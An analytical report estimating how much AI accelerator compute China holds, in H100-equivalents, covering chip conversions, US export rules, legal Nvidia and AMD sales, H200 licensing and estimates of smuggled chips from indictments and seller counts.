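# China's stock of AI accelerators: its size, its holders and the share one training run could use

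## What is counted, and in what unit

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known accelerators are the data-center graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese internet companies, telecom operators and state laboratories have bought both, but no public register lists how many they hold. Researchers infer the number from sales records, smuggling cases, factory output, company accounts and other indirect evidence. The number matters to governments because the United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022 to limit the AI models that Chinese companies can build and run.

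Published totals differ widely, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because people count different things. They differ on whether to count chips or computing power, whether to count purchases or machines in service, and whether to include hardware outside China, such as in Malaysia, that engineers in China can use remotely.

### Training and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer feeds text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this until the predictions are good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that training Grok 4, a model that the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations in total.

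An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand of them would need a month, or three months at a third of their peak speed. The number of chips a developer has therefore limits how large a training run it can finish in a reasonable time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

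Inference is running the finished model. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the number of chips determines how many people it can serve and how fast. On a given number of chips, serving more people at once means slower output for each. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that in a November test, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 161 tokens a second for each of five simultaneous requests, but about 32 a second for each of 1,536.

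The two jobs also strain different parts of the chip. Training processes huge batches of text at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. To write a token, the chip has to read every weight in use from memory, along with the stored record of the conversation, but it does very little arithmetic. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts this at one or two operations per byte when few requests share the chip. An H100 could perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Serving many users together uses more of that capacity, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them.

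Any estimate of what China could put into a single model also has to account for how the chips are connected. A company can spread its users over separate machines in many cities, but the chips in a training run need fast connections because they have to exchange results continually.

### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit speed instead.

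"Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. In its datasheet, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, exactly double the dense speed, on the assumption that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Dividing another chip's dense speed by that advertised figure gives half its true H100e.

Three chips show how the conversion works.

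The H20, A800 and H800 are the China-specific chips, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export rules. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations a second, about 0.15 of the H100's 1,979 trillion. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converts 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100e, which is the same ratio.

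ChinaTalk converts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips into 498,971 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.77 each. This ratio implies a peak of roughly 1,520 trillion operations a second per chip.

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, and the usual figure for it is 2.5 H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the B200 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second. Its 8-bit speed is half that, 4,500 trillion, or 2.3 H100e. The higher figure comes from Nvidia's GB200 systems, the form in which most customers buy Blackwell chips. Epoch AI notes that the chips in these systems are rated 10% higher than the standalone part. A smuggled B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server is therefore closer to 2.3 H100e, and an estimate that uses 2.5 is about a tenth too high.

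A million H20s amount to 150,000 H100e, a million H100s to a million, and a million B200s to about 2.3 to 2.5 million. A headline about a Chinese company with "a million Nvidia chips" could describe any of these stocks, and the largest is more than fifteen times the smallest in H100e.

### What the unit leaves out

The H100e measures only a chip's arithmetic speed, and its most important omission is memory. Accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and the speed at which the processor can read from them often limits inference. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes a second according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a consultancy estimate of 3.2 terabytes a second for the Ascend 910C.

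| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,520 | 0.77 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.43 |
| B200 (standalone) | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.39 |

Measured by memory bandwidth, a million H20s would count as 1.2 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure. ChinaTalk concedes this and calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models. That seems right for generating tokens, but it is less clear for reading long prompts, where the chip processes many tokens at once and arithmetic speed matters more.

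How chip performance is measured can also change a national total. One forecast puts the chips China would acquire in 2026, most of them legally imported H200s, at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s (an upgraded B200) if they are used for training and about 670,000 if they are used for inference. According to the table, an H200 has about 0.4 of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed and 0.6 of its memory bandwidth, so counting by bandwidth instead of arithmetic would raise the total by only about half. The rest of the gap must come from further assumptions about how the chips perform in service.

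The second omission is the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's connections to other chips while keeping its arithmetic speed about the same, and ChinaTalk counts one H800 as one H100e. That is reasonable for a job on a single server, but it overstates the H800's usefulness in a training run across thousands of chips. The H20 has the opposite profile, with weaker arithmetic but faster links. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives its link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, against 400 for the A800.

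Links between chips matter for inference too. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a Blackwell chip in a GB300 rack has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A nearly identical chip linked in groups of eight instead of 72 has little more than half the capacity. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, worldwide capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

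H100e understates the inference performance of China's H20s relative to an H100. It also understates the performance of the newest American racks, probably by more, so a comparison of the two countries in H100e may still overstate China's position, though by how much is hard to say. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that Blackwell chips performed about as well as H200s on many inference workloads, but had an advantage of up to five times on the workloads that suit them best and 1.5 times in training. IFP expresses the training advantage as extra cost and uses the H200 as its baseline, whereas Epoch AI's figure is per chip and against the H100, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They do show that no single conversion rate works for inference.

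Software and reliability are harder to quantify. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will face higher costs when they cannot get them. According to ChinaTalk, no outsider has established whether Huawei's chips reach their stated speeds in practice. The 0.77 figure for the Ascend 910C is therefore best treated as an upper limit, at least for training.

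The H100e is still the sensible unit for a total, because it can be calculated from just a published specification and a chip count, and the results can be added across makers. It suits questions about training better than questions about inference.

### Sold, installed, working, reachable

Most estimates start from chips sold. Epoch AI relies mainly on the revenue that chip companies report, which they record when the hardware reaches their immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers. The finished server then has to reach its buyer, and installation can take further weeks or months. A total for the end of 2025 therefore includes some chips that were not yet in use, but excludes chips still in the seller's warehouse.

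Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, but ChinaTalk does not deduct burnt-out chips from its total. The effect is small so far. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 197,789 A100s, an older Nvidia model, before the controls of October 2022. All are now at least four years old, but together they come to only 62,363 H100e. Smuggled chips are a bigger worry, because Nvidia will not service large clusters of them and it is unclear how well other engineers can. Even a working chip may sit idle for part of the day or run well below its peak speed. Writers use "utilisation" for both, though they are separate quantities.

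The count also depends on whether it includes chips abroad. The in-country stock is every accelerator physically in mainland China, whether its owner imported it legally, smuggled it or bought it from a Chinese maker. Accessible compute is that stock plus the chips abroad that Chinese organisations own or rent. ChinaTalk's estimate, which runs to about the end of 2025, puts the in-country stock at 1.8 million H100e and remote access at another million. The total of 2.8 million has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the remote part is the least certain. Quoting the total as the stock in China would overstate ChinaTalk's in-country figure by more than half.

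The same confusion affects shares of the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of global AI compute since 2022 has landed in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk reports that China has access to about 14%, or 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million. The two estimates differ in date and method, and also in whether they count compute that landed in China or compute that China can access.

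Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the AI developer that uses them, and it notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Chips that a Chinese start-up rents from Alibaba therefore count as Alibaba's, and any it rents from an American cloud company do not count toward China's total. "China" in these data means companies based there, whether or not the state owns them.

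US law also long treated owning chips and renting time on them differently. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence since November 2023 to receive advanced chips, even at a site abroad. Renting time on someone else's chips faced few obstacles until November 2026, which gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips abroad rather than own them.

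### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules that shaped the stock. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts chips that combine fast arithmetic with fast links, among them the A100, and Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800 with slower links.
- October 2023: BIS extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800, and Nvidia develops the H20.
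- April 2025: the US government halts sales of the H20.
- January 2026: BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case licensing, after an announcement by President Trump on 8 December 2025.
- November 2026: BIS requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers, wherever they are, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS uses its own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. TPP is in effect the H100e on another scale, and it also leaves out memory and link speed. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400. Because the export rule was based on arithmetic performance, Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory and fast links and still sell it in China.

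The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), closes that gap by setting ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for case-by-case review. The H200 is below both ceilings, while the B200 exceeds them, with 36,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes a second. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the chips would presumably owe a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for the testing the rule requires.

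The threshold for remote access is 12 million TPP in one data center or a linked group of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, a tiny cluster compared with those used for large training runs. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from then to obtain a licence. Figures for accessible compute from before that date may therefore soon be too high.

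## Sales records: legal imports and buying ahead of export rules

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's in-country stock. Nvidia and AMD, the two American companies whose accelerators China has bought legally, publish their accounts every quarter. ChinaTalk puts legal purchases at about 460,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of its in-country total, and trusts this figure more than any other part of its estimate. But the accounts report sales in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires several assumptions.

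### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI splits the revenue in a company's earnings reports among its products, using what executives say about each one. It then divides each product's revenue by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts. For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* assigns $351 million to the A800. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is 29,250 chips, with a range of about 22,000 to 38,000. An A800 has 0.315 of an H100's speed, so the quarter's sales come to about 9,200 H100e.

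The largest case is the H20, which brought Nvidia about $18 billion in revenue, nearly all of it by April 2025. At about $12,000 a chip, that is 1.5 million H20s, or about 220,000 H100e at 0.15 H100e each.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the price. At $10,000 a chip, the same revenue would mean 1.8 million H20s, or 270,000 H100e; at $14,000, 1.3 million, or 190,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* reports that plentiful supply and competition from Huawei forced Nvidia to cut the price. The later prices matter most because sales grew quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites an analyst's estimate of 50% growth every quarter.

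Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024. Most of them must have been H20s, since the A800 and H800 were already restricted. Nvidia then reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, which is about 380,000 more chips at $12,000 each. The total is close to 1.4 million, which is reassuring as a rough check, although the second number relies on the same assumed price.

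Estimating computing power from Nvidia's total revenue in China also requires knowing which chips were sold, because computing power per dollar varies widely between them. At $12,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 26,000 H100e of A800s but only 12,500 H100e of H20s. If the H800 cost $25,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in early 2023, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H100e of H800s.

### The count, model by model

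ChinaTalk takes its figures for Nvidia's China-specific chips from Epoch AI's data and adds estimates for the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold worldwide. It gives unit counts down to the single chip, but they are estimates, so the table rounds them.

| Chip | Main period of legal sale to China | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
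| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

About three-quarters of the chips are H20s, but they supply less than half of the computing power. The H800 supplies a quarter of it with only 6% of the chips. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the ban, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model and R1's predecessor, V3, largely on H800s and H20s.

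ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. That range is narrow for this subject, with the top less than one and a half times the bottom. Three of the four Nvidia models are China-specific, so almost every unit sold went there. The exceptions are small. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which at $12,000 each is about 40,000 chips, or 6,000 H100e.

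The A100 figure is the least certain. Nvidia sold the chip worldwide before the first export controls, and nobody outside the company knows how many went to China. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of all A100s sold before the controls. If ChinaTalk's figure corresponds to 15%, the true number could be from 132,000 to 264,000 chips, or 42,000 to 83,000 H100e. The A800 and H800 figures are also indirect. Nvidia never published revenue for either model, so Epoch AI infers both figures from what Chinese customers spent on Nvidia products at the time.

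The entry for AMD's MI308X is probably too high. AMD made the chip to comply with the same US rule as the H20, which barred chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. At 0.66 H100e, an MI308X would score about 10,500, far over the limit. If it is about as fast as an H20, the 32,500 chips come to 5,000 H100e instead of 21,500. This correction would lower the total by less than 4%, which is well within ChinaTalk's interval.

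Epoch AI's median estimate for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. The Nvidia rows of ChinaTalk's count add up to about 440,000, and the difference may come from A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk relies on Epoch AI's data for much of its count. An error in Epoch AI's assumed H20 price would affect both.

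### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have twice placed very large orders for chips that the US government then restricted. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for delivery in 2024. In October BIS extended its restrictions to the A800 and H800. The A800 order is consistent with ChinaTalk's count of 121,000 A800s. Nvidia could not legally ship whatever remained of the 2024 order, so counting all $5 billion as chips in China would probably overstate the stock by well over 100,000 chips.

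The rush for the H20 was larger. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. At $12,000 each, that would be 1.3 million chips, nearly as many H20s as Nvidia ever sold. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. For the quarter ending in late April, Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. At the same price, those sales would be about 380,000 chips, less than a third of the number ordered in roughly the same period.

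Purchases then almost stopped. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supplies that it no longer expected to use. That summer the US government agreed to license the H20 again, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales, or some 4,000 chips, for the quarter to October 2025. Cumulative legal Nvidia sales were therefore almost the same at the end of 2025 as in April 2025.

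Orders can exceed deliveries even without a ban, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. The latest example is the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful Nvidia workstation card that US rules still allow Chinese companies to buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of these cards at about $11,400 each, according to an October Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said that Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. None of these cards belongs in a count of China's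 stock until Nvidia reports deliveries.

### What stockpiling does to a count

A count based on revenue leaves out orders that Nvidia never filled, but it includes chips that a buyer has received and put in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out GPUs, took about three months to start using new chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave has little reason to wait, since idle chips cost it money, but a Chinese company that expects an export ban has a reason to buy chips before it has room or power for them.

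Stockpiling therefore makes the stock look more useful than it is, though less so as companies install the chips. No public data show how many H20s were still in storage at the end of 2025. Most had been in China for at least eight months by then, and demand for computing power was strong, so the number was probably small compared with 1.5 million.

Resale can lead to double counting. If one company buys 10,000 H20s and sells half of them to another, the national total stays at 10,000, but a researcher who adds up each company's reported purchases may count 5,000 of the chips twice. Nvidia's own sales records avoid this because Nvidia sells each chip only once, but they are a poor guide to who has the chips now. That weakness affects estimates of each company's holdings more than estimates of the total stock.

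Chinese chipmakers stockpiled too, mainly memory and dies, but those become accelerators only when someone assembles them.

### The H200: many licences, few deliveries

Sales of the H200 could have more than tripled the legal total. The chip has the arithmetic speed of an H100, and China's legal purchases up to the end of 2025 were equivalent to 460,000 H100s. Since the licensing change of January 2026, the US government has approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, so the ten companies could buy up to a million in total.

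The US government was not the main obstacle to H200 sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

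China's government has used its own approval process to keep imports small because it wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, officials wanted them to put Chinese chips first. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

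In August Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had about 10,000 each by early November, and others said that small quantities had also come in through intermediaries.

The same Reuters report says about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Many may never get it. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

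On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centers in the quarter. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

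Depending on which of these numbers one uses, the H200 adds anything from a few tens of thousands of chips to a million:

| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US allowances, if all ten companies have the maximum | 1,000,000 |
| Held in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Implied by $2.4 billion of sales at $20,000 to $30,000 a chip | 80,000 to 120,000 |
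| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, August 2026 | about 20,000 |
| Deliveries if "several" companies means three to six | 30,000 to 60,000 |

The figure for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, since Kessler described exports as minimal less than two weeks before the quarter began. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips, in which case Nvidia would not yet have recorded a sale to a Chinese customer. The number may also be wrong, because it comes from two anonymous sources. Nvidia's revenue is better evidence of what it sold, but it does not show which side of the border the chips are on.

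Prices suggest that few of the H200s have entered China. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to face such prices if hundreds of thousands of the chips had already arrived.

The deliveries reported so far would raise ChinaTalk's legal total from 460,000 H100e to about 500,000 as of December 2026. If every chip behind the $2.4 billion is on the mainland, the total is closer to 560,000. These figures leave out RTX cards and any AMD chips delivered since ChinaTalk made its count. If there are in fact 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would more than double the legal total, but only China's government can let them into the mainland.

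## Indictments, trade data and market reports: estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are restricted accelerators that entered mainland China without the licence US law requires. ChinaTalk estimates that they totalled 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, almost as much as its estimate of 460,000 for legal purchases. The smuggling estimate is far less certain, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Nvidia records a chip that someone later smuggles as an ordinary sale, for example to a customer in Singapore or Malaysia, and its accounts do not show whether the chip then went to China.

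There are two common ways to estimate a flow that nobody records. One is to add up the known cases and divide by the share of the flow that is usually detected. If investigators have found 100 chips and normally find a quarter of smuggled chips, the estimate is 400. The other is to multiply the number of sellers by the volume each one sells.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling both where chips leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and where they reach buyers in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. The median is about 530,000 H100e for diversion and about 700,000 for resale. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures run to the end of 2025 and exclude chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

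### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts with allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case, at about 141,000 H100e, and the Megaspeed case, at about 111,000, account for nine-tenths of the computing power. Ten smaller cases make up the rest.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to break the export rules. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

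Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 each, and assumes that half were B200s. At the same price and mix, $510 million is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. The indictment puts a dollar figure on deliveries only for those weeks, though it also alleges that most of the servers went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has since admitted breaking the export rules, while the co-founder denies the charges. The plea is good evidence that chips were shipped, but it does not show how many.

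The Megaspeed figure is much weaker. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's table are the difference between these two numbers. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

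Nvidia says it has found no sign that Megaspeed's chips went to China. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an Nvidia spokesman said that its staff had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, says Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

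The US government has not resolved the question either. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed had stalled, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In a joint statement (2026), the Departments of Commerce and Justice disputed recent press accounts and said that the Justice Department had taken over the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. There were no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

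The smaller cases show that the number of chips ordered can differ greatly from the number that reach China. In the Hao Global case, the buyer first agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that reached China according to the plea deal. In another case, Singapore charged three men over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

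### From 282,000 to 530,000

To get from the allegations to a total, Epoch AI makes two general adjustments. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, and that about 25% of diverted computing power has come to light. Applying both to the full list gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

That is far above the published median of 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI also discounts the two largest cases individually. Some of the chips in those cases may never have reached China, so Epoch AI counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, and between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips. The table shows the result of using the midpoint of each range.

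| Case | Alleged H100e | Range in the model | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 70,000 to 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 0 to 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 30,000 | about 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Using 191,000 instead of 282,000 in the same multiplication gives about 610,000 H100e, which removes most of the discrepancy. The remaining 80,000 could come from further discounts on the smaller cases or from where the typical value falls within the Megaspeed range. If that value is about 30,000 H100e instead of 55,000, the result is almost exactly 530,000.

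The conversion from chips to H100e may also be slightly high. The totals for both large cases imply 2.5 H100e per B200. Using 2.3, the figure for ordinary servers, would lower the alleged total by about 18,000 H100e, or 6%.

The detection rate matters much more. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for it of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are nearly the same, 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate of smuggled chips, but it does affect the low end. With 191,000 H100e of discounted cases and 80% accuracy, the total would be about 255,000 H100e at a detection rate of 60%, 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

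No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI draws on research into detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier sales. That is reasonable, but fraud investigators and export-control officers have very different powers and budgets. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, found that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

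A rate of 25% means that three chips went undetected for every one detected. Two cases make up most of the known total, so the undetected chips would have to come from several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones. Big schemes should be easier to spot, which is a reason to think the true rate is above 25%. But cases can take a long time to become public, and new ones keep appearing. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers an arrest made after Epoch AI published its estimate. At the price and mix assumed for Supermicro, $300 million of servers would contain about 17,000 H100e.

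Epoch AI writes that the true total is "almost certainly" above 300,000 H100e, but its model does not quite support that much confidence. The 90% interval for the combined estimate starts at 290,000, which leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that the total is below 300,000. The interval for the diversion estimate alone starts at 180,000.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate starts from the number of sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found a similar number. In an estimate published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist halved and doubled the figure to get a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024. Epoch AI uses the same interval for 2024 and a wider one, 20 to 200, for 2025,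 when journalists published fewer counts.

The volume per seller is much harder to estimate. Both models use a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric mean of the two ends of this range is about 1,560 chips. With 75 sellers, the total would be about 117,000 chips a year.

The total also depends on how closely the sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If they move in step, the median total is 117,000 chips. If they are independent, the 75 sellers will almost always include a few very large ones, which raise the average. Assuming a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the average is then about 2,700 chips per seller and the total is about 200,000. Grunewald and Fist draw one average for the whole market in each run of their simulation, which gives a very wide range of results. Epoch AI's approach falls between these, combining a market-wide shock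 with separate variation for each seller.

Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a visible seller. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market that reporters can observe, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban increased demand. It bases this on a Financial Times investigation, which PC Gamer summarises in *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. Epoch AI converts the reported $1 billion of sales over three months into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

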